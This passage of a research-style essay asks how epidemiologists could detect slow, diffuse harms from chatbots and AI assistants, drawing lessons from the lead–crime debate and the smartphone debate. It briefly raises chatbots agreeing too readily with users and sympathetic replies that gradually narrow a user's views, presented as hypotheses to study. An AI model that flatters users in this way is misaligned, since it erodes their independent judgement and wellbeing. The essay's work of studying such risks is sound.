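# Detecting slow, population-wide harms from deployed AI systems

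## What makes a harm slow and population-wide, and why lead is the comparison

A diffuse harm is small for most individuals but spread over a large population. Researchers have begun to ask whether AI systems in everyday use harm people's thinking, mood and relationships in this way. These systems include companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support whether or not a company built them for that; AI assistants, which answer questions and take over tasks at school and work; and recommendation systems, which choose and order what a person sees in a feed. For example, a pupil might get slightly worse at working through a problem alone, or a lonely adult might become slightly less inclined to ring a friend. It is an open question whether this is happening on any scale.

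Reports of single incidents are a poor way to detect slow, population-wide harms. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that an investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous chatbot answer but has nothing comparable to inspect when a user's confidence or reliance changes gradually. Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the replies may make any other view harder to consider. Li and colleagues offer this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it is common.

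A harm is slow and population-wide when it has four features. The effect on each person is too small for that person or a doctor to notice. The effect appears only after a delay, often of years. Nearly everyone is exposed, which leaves few unexposed people for comparison. The outcome also has many other possible causes, any of which could account for a given case.

Childhood exposure to lead, a toxic metal that oil companies added to petrol for much of the twentieth century, had all four. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that over 90% of Americans born between 1951 and 1980 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as small children, the level at which American doctors in 2015 would have followed up a case. They put the average loss at 2.6 IQ points for each person alive in 2015, and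 at 5.9 points for those born between 1966 and 1970. IQ tests have a standard deviation (SD, the usual spread among people) of 15 points, so the average loss is about 0.17 SD. That is too small for a teacher to notice in a child, but it adds up to 824 million points over the whole population. These figures are partly a reconstruction, because the national blood surveys began only in 1976. For earlier years, McFarland and colleagues inferred children's lead levels from petrol consumption, and they took the IQ loss per unit of lead from other studies.

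### Cause and effect in one teenager

Suppose a 15-year-old girl talks to a companion chatbot every evening for a year and is more depressed at the end than at the start. Did the chatbot cause the change?

The exposure is what researchers want to know the effect of, including its amount and duration. Here it is daily conversation with a chatbot over twelve months. The outcome is what the exposure may have changed. Both need precise definitions. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) sketches a study of almost exactly this case. Researchers would recruit adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression and measure a year of chatbot use from the teenagers' own reports and their phones' usage logs. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a depression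 questionnaire for adolescents.

Saying that the chatbot caused the girl's depression means comparing her year with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the exposure. The counterfactual depends on what she would have done with her evenings instead. The chatbot may have harmed her a good deal if she would have seen friends, but it may have done no harm or even helped if she would have lain awake scrolling through videos. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers use other teenagers who did not use a chatbot, and the value of the study depends on how well those teenagers stand in for her.

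A girl who uses a chatbot heavily may be depressed for another reason. Perhaps her parents separated that year, which lowered her mood and left her alone in the evenings, when she turned to the chatbot. A third factor that influences both exposure and outcome is called a confounder. It can create an association where the chatbot did nothing, or hide a real harm, for instance if the heaviest users come from prosperous homes where depression is rarer. Parikh and colleagues list earlier mental health, family income and education, social media use and relations with peers as the obvious confounders. Researchers can adjust only for the ones they measure.

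Reverse causation is a different problem, in which the outcome leads to the exposure. The girl may have turned to the chatbot because she was already unhappy. Excluding teenagers with an earlier diagnosis only partly helps, because low mood can begin months before a diagnosis. Causation can also run in both directions at once. Li and colleagues note that when a user grows more isolated, the assistant may be a contributor to the isolation, a response to it, or both.

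### Why a small effect matters, and why it is hard to see

If an ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), 2.3% of people fall more than 2 SD below the average. On an IQ test, these are the people who score under 70. If an exposure then lowers everyone's ability by 0.2 SD, or 3 IQ points, the same cut-off is only 1.8 SD below the new average, and 3.6% of people fall below it. In a population of 50 million, that is about 660,000 more people. A change that hardly anyone could notice in a single person has increased the size of the group in most need of help by more than half.

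The calculation assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount, but a real exposure may well affect some people more than others. It also counts only people who cross a threshold. Bellinger (2018), in *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors*, argues that there is no good reason to count a fall in IQ from 73 to 68 as a loss of health but ignore a fall from 76 to 71. By his count, American children under five had lost nearly 23 million IQ points to lead, compared with 5 million to traumatic brain injury. Nearly half of the lead total came from the very large number of children with less than 2.1 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, a level far too low to bring a child to a doctor's attention.

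The same effect looks negligible when researchers ask how much of the difference between people it explains. If a share *p* of the population is exposed, and exposure lowers those people's ability by *d* standard deviations, the exposure adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance. With half the population exposed and *d* at 0.2, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.01, compared with a variance of 1 from everything else, so the exposure explains about 1% of the variation between people. A reader who saw only that figure might well dismiss the harm, even though the exposure still puts some 330,000 extra people below the cut-off.

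The two ways of measuring can give very different results, as they do for smoking. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001) reports on a long-running study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer. Yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer, so smoking is a poor predictor of who will, but it still causes nearly all the deaths that researchers would want to prevent.

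As *p* approaches 1, the product *p*(1 − *p*) approaches zero. At 95% exposure the effect explains about 0.2% of the variation, and at 100% it explains none, although the harm to the population is then at its greatest. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this point without a formula in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). He argued that when everyone in a population has the same exposure, the standard methods of his field will fail to detect its effect. Those methods compare sick people with healthy ones, or follow a group over time to see who falls ill, so they would pick out only the people who are most susceptible. In Marmot's restatement of the argument, if every adult had smoked the same amount for the same number of years, no comparison of individuals would identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Researchers would find genes and occupations that made some smokers more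 vulnerable, and might take those for the whole explanation.

To detect a population-wide harm, researchers can compare the population with a less exposed one, or with itself at another time. These comparisons can mislead, because countries and decades differ in many ways at once. Timing matters for AI because once every pupil in a country does homework with an assistant, a survey of those pupils can no longer show how the assistant has affected them as a group, only which of them cope worst.

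### The dispute over lead and crime

Researchers no longer seriously doubt that lead damages children's brains, but since about 2000 they have disagreed about whether it also drove up crime. According to the lead–crime hypothesis, lead makes young children more impulsive and less successful at school, and some of them go on to commit crimes when they reach the peak age for offending, about 20 years later. Leaded petrol would then help to explain why American crime rose from the 1960s, and its removal between 1975 and 1985 would help to explain why crime fell after 1990. Reyes, in *Environmental Policy as Social Policy?* (2007), compared American states that lost their lead at different speeds and attributed significant declines in violent crime to the removal. Researchers disagree mainly about the size of the effect, which is hard to measure because much else changed over 20 years, including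 police numbers, prison sentences, the crack cocaine trade and access to abortion, and because lead was heaviest in poor inner-city districts that had high crime for other reasons. Hall, Land and colleagues (2013), in *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*, found that lead accounted for 56 to 90% of the variation in crime in studies of whole areas but typically less than 1% in studies of individuals, and they took this gap as the chief reason to doubt the large estimates. The gap is a weaker reason for doubt than it looks, because the two percentages measure different things and an exposure that explains 1% of the differences between people can still add greatly to the number of extreme cases. Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022), in *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, also pooled 24 studies and concluded that the apparent effect had been inflated by publication bias, the tendency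 to publish striking or expected results more readily.

### Personal and ambient exposure to AI

Everyone agreed on what exposure to lead was, but what counts as exposure to AI is still unsettled. Parikh and colleagues propose borrowing a distinction from air pollution research, between the pollution in a city's air and the amount a given resident breathes in. Personal exposure to AI is a person's own use of it, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom or relying on it for comfort. Ambient exposure reaches people through feeds, institutions and other users, whether or not they use AI themselves. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still have an algorithm determine the outcome of their insurance claim or how long they can safely wait in an emergency department.

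This undermines the most natural comparison group, people who don't use chatbots. A classmate of the 15-year-old may avoid chatbots entirely and still watch the same algorithmic feed. She may also see less of her friends because they now spend their evenings with chatbots. This is called interference, where one person's exposure affects another's outcome. A study that compares the two girls can at best find the effect of personal use. Any harm that reaches both of them cancels out, which is Rose's problem again, but only for the ambient part.

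Personal use still varies widely. Parikh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 57% of American adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. By the formula above, a share near one half gives comparisons between individuals the most variation to use. But users and non-users also differ in education. In total, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, against 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree, and education is associated with better health for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Parikh and colleagues also found no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health outcomes. They concede that their distinction is not always clean, since a person who scrolls through health advice in a feed chooses to read it, but an algorithm chooses what appears there.

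The product also changes while researchers study it. A company may replace the model behind a chatbot between the first questionnaire and the last, so a year of "daily use" could cover two or three different systems, and even a careful study may describe a chatbot that is no longer on the market. Because the chatbot also adapts to each user, two teenagers who use it for the same number of hours may have different conversations, one about algebra and the other about whether anyone loves her. For these reasons, Parikh and colleagues want researchers to record hours of use along with which tools a person uses, for what purpose, how dependent the person has become on them, and the rules and model properties behind those tools.

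### Where the comparison with lead fails

Lead is a useful comparison because researchers have spent decades learning which methods give misleading results for slow, population-wide harms, but it is a poor guide to the effects of AI.

Unlike lead, AI can help people. Bellinger describes lead as having no level that is safe for the brain, while Li and colleagues cite studies in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. Parikh and colleagues expect that moderate use may do good and extreme use may do harm. If so, doubling the exposure might not double the effect, and could even reverse it. An average can also hide harm when some people benefit. If half of a population gained 0.2 SD and the other half lost 0.2 SD, a study of averages would find no effect, but the share of people more than 2 SD below the average would rise from 2.3% to about 2.5%, or roughly 100,000 more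 people in a population of 50 million. Researchers also have to say in advance which changes count as harm, since good advice is supposed to change what people think and do.

Laboratories everywhere can measure lead in blood in the same unit, but no comparable test exists for exposure to AI. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) could therefore combine data on 1,333 children from seven studies into one curve. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a further rise from 10 to 20 with a loss of 1.9, so the loss per microgram was greatest at low levels. Nobody can draw such a curve for chatbots, because an hour of conversation is not a consistent measure of exposure to anything in particular. Lead also stays in the body. Hall and colleagues recount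 how researchers in New Zealand measured childhood exposure from the milk teeth of about a thousand children and later compared it with their criminal records. A teenager's conversations with a chatbot leave no such physical record, so if neither she nor the company keeps the logs, nobody in 2040 will be able to reconstruct her exposure.

Children took in lead from air and dust without choosing to, so the main worry in lead research is confounding by poverty and neighbourhood. People choose to open a chatbot, often because of how they already feel, which makes reverse causation a much larger threat to studies of personal AI use than to studies of lead.

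Biologists can explain how lead does its damage. Higney and colleagues write that lead chemically resembles calcium, since both readily form ions with a double positive charge, and that calcium is essential to cell growth and to the working of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Lead is therefore particularly harmful to a developing brain, and researchers have linked it to poorer nerve conduction and reduced brain matter. Such evidence made it plausible to interpret the statistics as causal even where they were weak. There are candidate mechanisms for AI, such as chatbots agreeing too readily with their users or taking time from friends and sleep, but none has comparable support as a route to lasting harm. Researchers studying AI's effects on people will therefore have much less biological evidence to support causal claims.

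## National trends and comparisons between places

The claim that lead caused crime began with a comparison between a country and its own past. In 1994, the economist Rick Nevin was advising the American housing department on the costs and benefits of removing lead paint when his client suggested that he also look at violent crime.

Nevin (2000), in *How Lead Exposure Relates to Temporal Changes in IQ*, compared the amount of lead per person that American refiners put into petrol each year from 1941 with the violent crime that police recorded from 1960 to 1998. Both series rise for decades and then fall, but crime peaks about 20 years later. Nevin therefore shifted the lead series forward in time, trying every lag from 15 to 28 years, and kept the one that fitted best. For violent crime as a whole, this was 23 years. At that lag, lead and teenage unemployment together accounted for 90% of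 the variation in the crime rate. He thought the lag made sense because violent offenders are mostly in their late teens and twenties.

The 90% measures how closely the fitted line follows the crime curve, not the share of crime that lead caused. Any other series with the same shape would also have given 90%.

*Understanding International Crime Trends* (Nevin, 2007) extended the comparison to nine countries. Nevin estimated young children's blood lead from petrol use and blood surveys, then tested lags of 5 to 45 years between lead exposure and crime. With the countries pooled, a 19-year lag fitted overall crime best, and at that lag lead alone accounted for 63 to 95% of the variation within each country. Crime trends differed greatly between the countries. For example, the American burglary rate was 50% above Britain's in 1974 but 56% below it by 2002. A fit across several such different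 trends is harder to attribute to chance than a fit to one country's trend.

The journalist Kevin Drum brought the idea to a wide public with *America's Real Criminal Element* (2013), a Mother Jones cover story which said that lead from petrol might account for up to 90% of the changes in violent crime over the previous 50 years. When he asked Nevin whether any country had failed to fit the pattern, Nevin answered, "Not one." Knight Science Journalism counted more than 17,000 Facebook likes for the article within its first week, and the Equal Justice Initiative's *Studies Show Lead Linked to Violent Crime Trends* (2013) repeated the 90% figure. But Drum also pointed out that sales of vinyl records rose after the war and fell in the 1980s, and in Mother Jones' *Crime Is at its Lowest Level in 50 Years* (2013) he conceded that the curve alone would be thin evidence. He relied instead on brain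 scans and on the agreement between studies of countries, states, cities and individuals. This is reasonable if the different kinds of study don't share the same weaknesses.

### How easily two curves match

Two unrelated series can correlate strongly because both rise and then fall over the same period. For example, a smooth arch (half of a sine wave) and a tent with straight sides, both starting at zero, peaking after 20 years and returning to zero after 40, have a correlation of 0.98, so each "explains" 96% of the variation in the other. Forty annual figures provide much less information than forty independent observations, because each year's figure is close to the one before. A series that rises once and falls once shows little beyond when it peaked and how steep its sides were, and researchers who can freely choose the lag between two series can make their peaks line up.

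As a safeguard, Nevin checked each lag against the ages at which police arrested people for that crime. His American results for 1960 to 1998 follow.

| Crime | Best-fitting lag (years) | Most common age at arrest | Median age at arrest | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 18 | 18–23 | 23–29 | 60% |
| Robbery | 19 | 17–18 | 19–22 | 79% |
| Rape | 21 | 18–21 | 22–27 | 87% |
| Assault | 23 | 18–24 | 25–28 | 89% |
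| All violent crime | 23 | 18–21 | 22–26 | 90% |

The check is loose. For all violent crime, the most common and median ages together run from 18 to 26, so nine of the 14 lags that Nevin tried would have counted as agreement. Murder also has a shorter lag than robbery, which is odd because people arrested for murder are typically older.

The results also depend on the period chosen. When Nevin extended the murder-rate analysis back to 1900 and added lead from paint, the best-fitting lag rose from 18 to 21 years and the share of variation explained fell from 60% to 46%. Across countries, the best-fitting lag for overall crime ranged from 14 or 15 years in West Germany and France to 26 in Australia, and for robbery in France it was 36. Nevin replied that the fit was usually still good at the common lag, and that no country showed a link between burglary and lead at lags under 10 years or over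 38, but that still leaves a wide range of lags.

Whether Nevin's claim that every country fitted holds also depends on the crime. Murder had no relationship with average blood lead in West Germany, and in Australia more lead went with slightly fewer murders. Nevin suggested that murder depends on severe poisoning, which was probably rare in West Germany because the war had destroyed so much old housing with lead paint. This may be right, but he needed the extra hypothesis only because the original one had failed there. Adding unemployment to the analysis cut his estimate for lead and overall crime by 84% in France, leaving it statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by about half in West Germany, although he wrote that it made no substantive difference.

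Nevin's better argument used the ages of offenders to test a prediction that the national curve cannot test. If lead matters in infancy, crime should fall first among people born after the lead had gone, and only later among older people. In 1994, the arrest rate for violent crime was 29% higher at age 16 than at 22. By 2001 it was 12% lower. The 16-year-olds of 2001 were born in the mid-1980s, after most of the lead had been removed from American petrol, and the 22-year-olds were born before. A general increase in police or prison places would not obviously produce this pattern. The end of the crack cocaine trade might, if the trade had drawn in mainly teenagers, so the evidence is only suggestive.

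### Which crimes the police recorded

Another problem with the American curve is that Nevin used police crime figures, which leave out crimes that nobody reports and crimes that officers do not record. Since 1973 the government has also surveyed people about whether they have been victims of crime. According to *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025), the survey now covers about 240,000 people a year, and victims reported only 57% of aggravated assaults to the police in 2023. Homicide records are the most reliable of the three sources, because health authorities count the deaths separately.

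The three sources show different trends for the 1970s and early 1980s. Police figures for rape and aggravated assault rose steadily, while the rates in the victim survey generally fell. Homicide fluctuated without a sustained rise. Between 1973 and 2008, the correlation between police and survey figures was 0.83 for robbery but only 0.02 for aggravated assault. The low correlation for assault matters a lot for the lead curve, because aggravated assault made up 54% of the violent crime in Nevin's American data.

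In *Lead and Crime*, a review for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, VerBruggen (2021) lists reasons why police may have recorded more violence even if no more of it took place. Police forces adopted computers and 911 call systems, and attitudes to violence against women changed. Lauritsen and Lopez also attribute part of the rise in police figures between 1973 and 1992 to greater police productivity.

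The association between petrol lead and serious violence disappears when the victim survey or the homicide records replace the police figures, both at Nevin's lag of 23 years and at the 22 years that Reyes used in her study of American states. The famous match is therefore probably a product of how the police kept their records, at least in part. However, the victim survey leaves out homeless people, prisoners and children under 12, and a new questionnaire in 1992–93 raised the rates of some violent crimes. The objection also does not refute Nevin's separate results for robbery, where the sources agree, or for murder, where he used a lag of 18 years, although a hypothesis is very hard to refute if the lag can be changed to answer an objection.

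All the sources show a large fall in violence since the early 1990s, but they can still disagree sharply about single years. From 2021 to 2022, police figures for violent crime fell by 2%, while the survey's rate of violent victimisation rose by 75%. This is partly because the survey assigns each crime to the year of the interview, which may be the year after it happened.

### From places to people

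Nevin also compared 124 American cities with one another. Those where more children had probably suffered severe lead paint poisoning around 1970 had higher murder rates in 1985–94. When he adjusted for the Black share of each city's population, the estimate for lead paint fell by more than four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. This drop is hard to interpret because Black families lived disproportionately in old, decaying housing. The adjustment may have removed confounding by poverty and segregation, or it may have removed part of the effect of lead itself. Nevin replied that Black residents of central cities also led the fall in murder in the 1990s, because their rate of offending dropped so steeply.

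Even a perfect comparison of cities would not show that the poisoned children were the ones who grew up to kill. Drawing conclusions about individuals from differences between groups or places is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* gave the classic demonstration, using literacy data from the 1930 American census. The correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.946 across nine large regions and 0.773 across the 48 states. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. Immigrants were somewhat more likely than people born in the United States to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.118, but regions with a higher percentage of immigrants had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.619,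 probably because immigrants settled where the other residents were well schooled.

Robinson showed how the different correlations are related:

*r*ₑ = [*r* − *r*ᵥᵥ √(1 − *a*²) √(1 − *b*²)] / (*a* *b*)

Here *r*ₑ is the correlation between areas, *r* is the correlation across all individuals, and *r*ᵥᵥ is the average correlation among individuals within an area. The terms *a* and *b* measure how strongly the exposure and the outcome cluster by area, from 0 for no clustering to 1 for complete clustering. Because *a* and *b* are usually small, dividing by their product can turn a weak individual correlation into a very strong one between areas.

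Suppose that three towns of 1,000 people differ in their use of companion chatbots and in how many residents are lonely.

| Town | Users | Lonely users | Non-users | Lonely non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| B | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
| C | 600 | 180 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |

A researcher who has only the totals for three towns sees that 20, 40 and 60% of residents use chatbots and 10, 20 and 30% are lonely. The points lie on a straight line, which implies that nobody would be lonely in a town without chatbots and half the residents would be lonely if everyone used them. Chatbot use therefore appears to raise a person's risk of loneliness by 50 percentage points. But within each town, users and non-users are equally likely to be lonely. Perhaps the third town lost its main employer, which left people both lonelier and with more time to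 talk to a chatbot.

In Robinson's formula, *r*ᵥᵥ is 0 and *a* and *b* are about 0.33 and 0.20. The correlation across all 3,000 people is 0.07, but dividing it by the product of *a* and *b*, also 0.07, gives a perfect correlation of 1 between the towns. A national survey that ignored where people lived would also be misleading, though by much less, because it would find that 23% of users were lonely, compared with 18% of non-users.

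Morgenstern (1995), in *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology*, explains that studies of groups lack data on how the variables combine within each group. The table above, for example, doesn't show how many users and how many non-users are lonely. He also notes that some variables describe the environment of a whole group, and these make the opposite mistake possible. Suppose chatbot use caused the loneliness in town C because so many people stayed at home that the clubs closed and the cafés emptied. Users and non-users would be equally affected, and the table would have the same numbers. A researcher who compared individuals within the towns would find no difference between users and non-users, and might wrongly conclude that chatbots were harmless.

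This is the ambient exposure described earlier, and a researcher cannot separate it from the lost-employer explanation with a single survey, even with complete data on every resident. The researcher would need to know what changed first, or to find towns where use rose for an unrelated reason. For the same reason, when studies of areas find larger effects than studies of individuals, as they do for lead and crime, the gap alone does not show which is wrong.

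### Phones and teenage distress

The same problems affect the debate over whether smartphones and social media have harmed teenagers. The psychologist Jean Twenge argued in the Atlantic in 2017 that they had, noting that several measures of American teenagers' well-being worsened around 2012, when the share of Americans with a smartphone passed half. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, developed the argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He holds that between 2010 and 2015 a childhood spent on phones replaced one spent playing with other children, reducing teenagers' sleep, attention and time with friends.

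In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs in American high schools, the share of students who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28% in 2011 to 42% in 2021. Among girls it rose from 36% to 57%. *Worldwide increases in adolescent loneliness* (2021), by Twenge, Haidt and colleagues, compares countries much as Nevin did, and reports that loneliness at school rose in 36 of 37 countries between 2012 and 2018. This makes purely American causes less likely, but the countries acquired smartphones at about the same time, so they are not independent tests.

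Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book in Nature, objected that he had mistaken correlation for causation. She argued that distressed teenagers may use social media more or differently, and that economic hardship, guns, violence and the opioid epidemic are other possible causes in the United States. She also cited an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between the spread of social media and well-being. Haidt answered that none of the rival causes explains why teenagers' mental health worsened in so many countries at the same time. Christopher Ferguson, another psychologist, disputes that there was such a widespread decline. He points out that suicide also rose among middle-aged Americans and that many countries where phones are just as common saw no similar rise among the young.

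As with crime, the choice of measure affects the answer. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie linked rises in teenagers' suicide-related hospital visits in New Jersey to new advice on screening girls for depression and to a change in how hospitals coded suicidal thoughts. Deaths are harder to miscount, and according to the CDC, the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by 62% between 2007 and 2021, which is too large a change to dismiss as record-keeping. But the rise began in 2007, before most American teenagers had a smartphone. The Pew Research Center found that only 37% had one in 2012.

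More recent figures have improved. Persistent sadness in the high school survey fell slightly to 40% in 2023. In the government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024. Pew found that 46% of teenagers were online almost constantly in both 2022 and 2024. A fall in depression while exposure stayed high is some evidence against the simplest version of Haidt's theory, but 2021 was a pandemic year, so some recovery was likely regardless of any effect of phones. The national survey also changed its methods during the pandemic, so its figures from before 2021 cannot be reliably compared with later ones.

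Haidt also argues that a teenager who gives up social media while all her friends stay on it is cut off from them, so comparisons between individuals miss much of the harm. He could be right, in which case the national trends would reflect a real effect. His argument also means that weak results from studies of individuals cannot count heavily against him, and that he needs evidence from whole schools or communities in which use changed for some other reason.

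### Test scores and loneliness since 2022

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious date from which to look for effects of AI on a whole population. But the average reading score of American 13- and 14-year-olds on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test given to a national sample, was already falling before then. It fell from 268 in 2013 to 263 in 2019, 260 in 2022 and 258 in 2024. The decline was about 0.8 points a year before the pandemic, 1 point a year across it, and 1 point a year after ChatGPT appeared. Someone who saw only the 2022 and 2024 scores would miss the earlier decline and might suspect AI assistants.

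AI could still have contributed to the decline in the national average from 2022 to 2024. Pupils' scores on the test have an SD of roughly 40 points. If half of all pupils had used an assistant in a way that set them back by 0.1 SD, the average would have fallen by 0.5 × 0.1 × 40, or 2 points, which is the whole decline. The decline could equally be a continuation of the old trend, with no contribution from AI. Or scores might have risen without AI as schools recovered from the pandemic, in which case the harm from AI could be larger than 2 points. The trend alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because they differ in what scores would have been without AI.

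Whether loneliness rose or fell as chatbots spread depends on the starting year. The share of American adults who told Gallup they had felt lonely for much of the previous day fell from 25% in early 2021 to 17% in early 2023, then rose to 20% in the late summer of 2024. Over the same period, lockdowns ended, more people returned to offices, prices rose sharply, and many schools restricted phones, all of which may also have affected loneliness. Further changes followed, such as Australia's minimum age for social media accounts.

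The pandemic will also keep affecting the figures for years, because children were at different ages when it happened. A child who missed the first year of school in 2020 will turn 14 in about 2029. If reading scores for that age group fall then, the drop could easily be mistaken for an effect of growing up with AI assistants.

National trends could still rule out very large effects. If AI assistants had set most pupils back by half a standard deviation, average reading scores would have dropped by well over 10 points, and only an equally large and unnoticed improvement in schools could have hidden the drop. For smaller effects, researchers would do better to write down in advance a pattern that other causes would not produce, as Nevin could have done with the ages of offenders. For example, they might predict that scores for unaided essay writing will fall more than scores for mental arithmetic,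 only in year groups old enough to use assistants for homework, and earlier in countries where pupils started using assistants sooner. Before the scores came in, they would have to name the tests, the starting year and the expected delay.

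## Surveys and studies that follow individuals over time

A survey of individuals avoids the ecological fallacy because it records the exposure and the outcome for each person. Gallup ran such a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which the news site 404 Media covered in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). A third of respondents had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

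A one-off survey like this is a good way to find out how many young people use companion chatbots, but it cannot show whether chatbots made any of them lonely, because it asks about use and loneliness at the same time. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, or something else may cause both. Chatbot use is also not always associated with more loneliness. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a one-off survey in Guangzhou, China, people who used AI for company were less lonely than others, especially if they had few human ties. Chatbots may affect older and younger people differently, or different kinds of people may use them in each age group.

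In a cohort study, researchers interview the same people repeatedly, so they can see whether heavy chatbot use came before a rise in loneliness. They can also adjust for initial differences, for example by comparing heavy users with non-users who were equally lonely a year earlier. This strengthens the evidence, but the order of events does not prove causation. A girl may turn to a chatbot because she senses that her friends are drifting away, months before she would tell a researcher that she is lonely. Researchers also cannot adjust for differences they never measured or for events between interviews.

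### Three groups of children exposed to lead

The best-known individual evidence on lead and crime comes from three cohorts, one in the United States and two in New Zealand.

| Cohort | People analysed | Lead measurement | Offending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati | About 250 | Repeated blood tests, from before birth to age 6½ | Arrests to age 33 | More arrests overall; unclear for violence |
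| Christchurch | 871 | Baby teeth, ages 6–9 | Convictions and self-reports, ages 14–21 | More convictions; unclear for self-reports |
| Dunedin | 553 | One blood test at age 11 | Convictions and self-reports to age 38 | Weak link; weaker still for violence |

*The Protean Toxicities of Lead*, a review, ranks the Cincinnati study as the strongest epidemiological evidence that early exposure leads to crime. When the participants were 19 to 24, each additional 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood at age six was associated with 1.5 times as many arrests for violence, after adjustment for sex, social class and the mother's IQ and education. *The association between lead exposure and crime* (Talayero, Robbins and colleagues, 2023) reports that by the time the participants were 33, lead before birth and at age six still predicted adult arrests overall and arrests for drugs, but none of the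 estimates for violent arrests was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

In an interview for *Long-Term Study Documents Link Between Adult Crime and Brain Damage*, from Cincinnati Children's, the imaging researcher Kim Cecil said that 73% of the Cincinnati children came from the lowest socioeconomic levels and that their mothers had an average IQ of 75. She also said that 22% of participants had never been arrested. She argued that the disadvantages that nearly all the children shared effectively cancel out, which makes the effect of lead easier to see. But this is true only of disadvantages that were equal, and families in the houses with the most flaking paint may have differed from their neighbours in other ways that affect offending.

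For the Christchurch study, published by David Fergusson and colleagues in 2008, researchers measured lead in the dentine of baby teeth. Teeth hold a record of years of exposure, whereas blood mainly reflects recent exposure because half the lead leaves it in roughly 36 days. Talayero and colleagues report that convictions rose in steps with the amount of lead, and that the estimate for children with more than 12 micrograms per gram of dentine was over twice that for children with 6 to 8.

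Amber Beckley and colleagues found a much weaker link between lead and crime in Dunedin in 2018. Higher lead levels were associated with somewhat higher odds of a conviction (an odds ratio of 1.23), but the data were compatible with anything from no effect (1.00) to an odds ratio of 1.51. For violent offences the odds ratio was 1.13, with a range from 0.82 to 1.55. In its summary of the study, Duke University (2017) said lead predicted convictions about as well as random chance.

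The Dunedin result matters because lead exposure there was not concentrated among the poor. In *Association of Childhood Blood Lead Levels With Cognitive Function and Socioeconomic Status*, Reuben, Caspi and colleagues (2017) found a correlation of only 0.03 between blood lead and parents' social class in the same cohort. Traffic fumes had reached children of every class. The correlation covers only the 579 children who gave blood, out of 803 assessed at the research unit. Those without a blood test had a childhood IQ about 2 points lower on average, but their class background did not differ significantly.

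Poverty could account for some of the association between lead and crime in Cincinnati, but not in Dunedin, where the association was weak. This suggests that poverty inflates the stronger associations found elsewhere. Dunedin's single blood test at age 11 was informative enough about exposure to predict IQ at 38, which weakens the objection that it was too crude to reveal an effect on crime. Reuben and colleagues found that each additional 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood was associated with an adult IQ 1.6 points lower, after adjustment for childhood IQ, the mother's IQ and social class.

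The Dunedin study does not rule out an effect of lead on crime. Only 53 participants had a conviction for violence, so the estimate is imprecise. About 94% had childhood blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre, which left few children with low exposure for comparison. Lead may also do more damage to children who are poor. An odds ratio of 1.23 would raise a conviction rate from 28% to 32%, which in a large population means many more offenders, even if lead levels poorly predict which individuals will offend.

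Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Talayero and colleagues describe a study of 212 children in Chicago in which lead exposure predicted antisocial behaviour in adolescence but not arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the young person. The effects in the 17 papers they reviewed were much smaller than those in studies of whole areas.

All these cohorts relied on evidence of exposure that someone had measured or kept decades earlier. In St. Louis, families donated baby teeth to science between 1958 and 1972. Harvard Chan School's *Prenatal lead exposure associated with worse cognitive function in adulthood* describes how Ruby Hickman and colleagues traced 715 of the donors, tested their memory and thinking, and measured the lead in their teeth. The donors were by then 62 on average, and most were women. Higher exposure in the second trimester of pregnancy was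 associated with lower scores, mainly among the women. No participant could have recalled that exposure, and without the teeth the researchers would have needed another 60 years to repeat the study. As in other studies of this kind, people who survive to 62 and volunteer may differ from those who do not. A similar study of AI would depend on stored records of use.

### When adjusting for a third factor is a mistake

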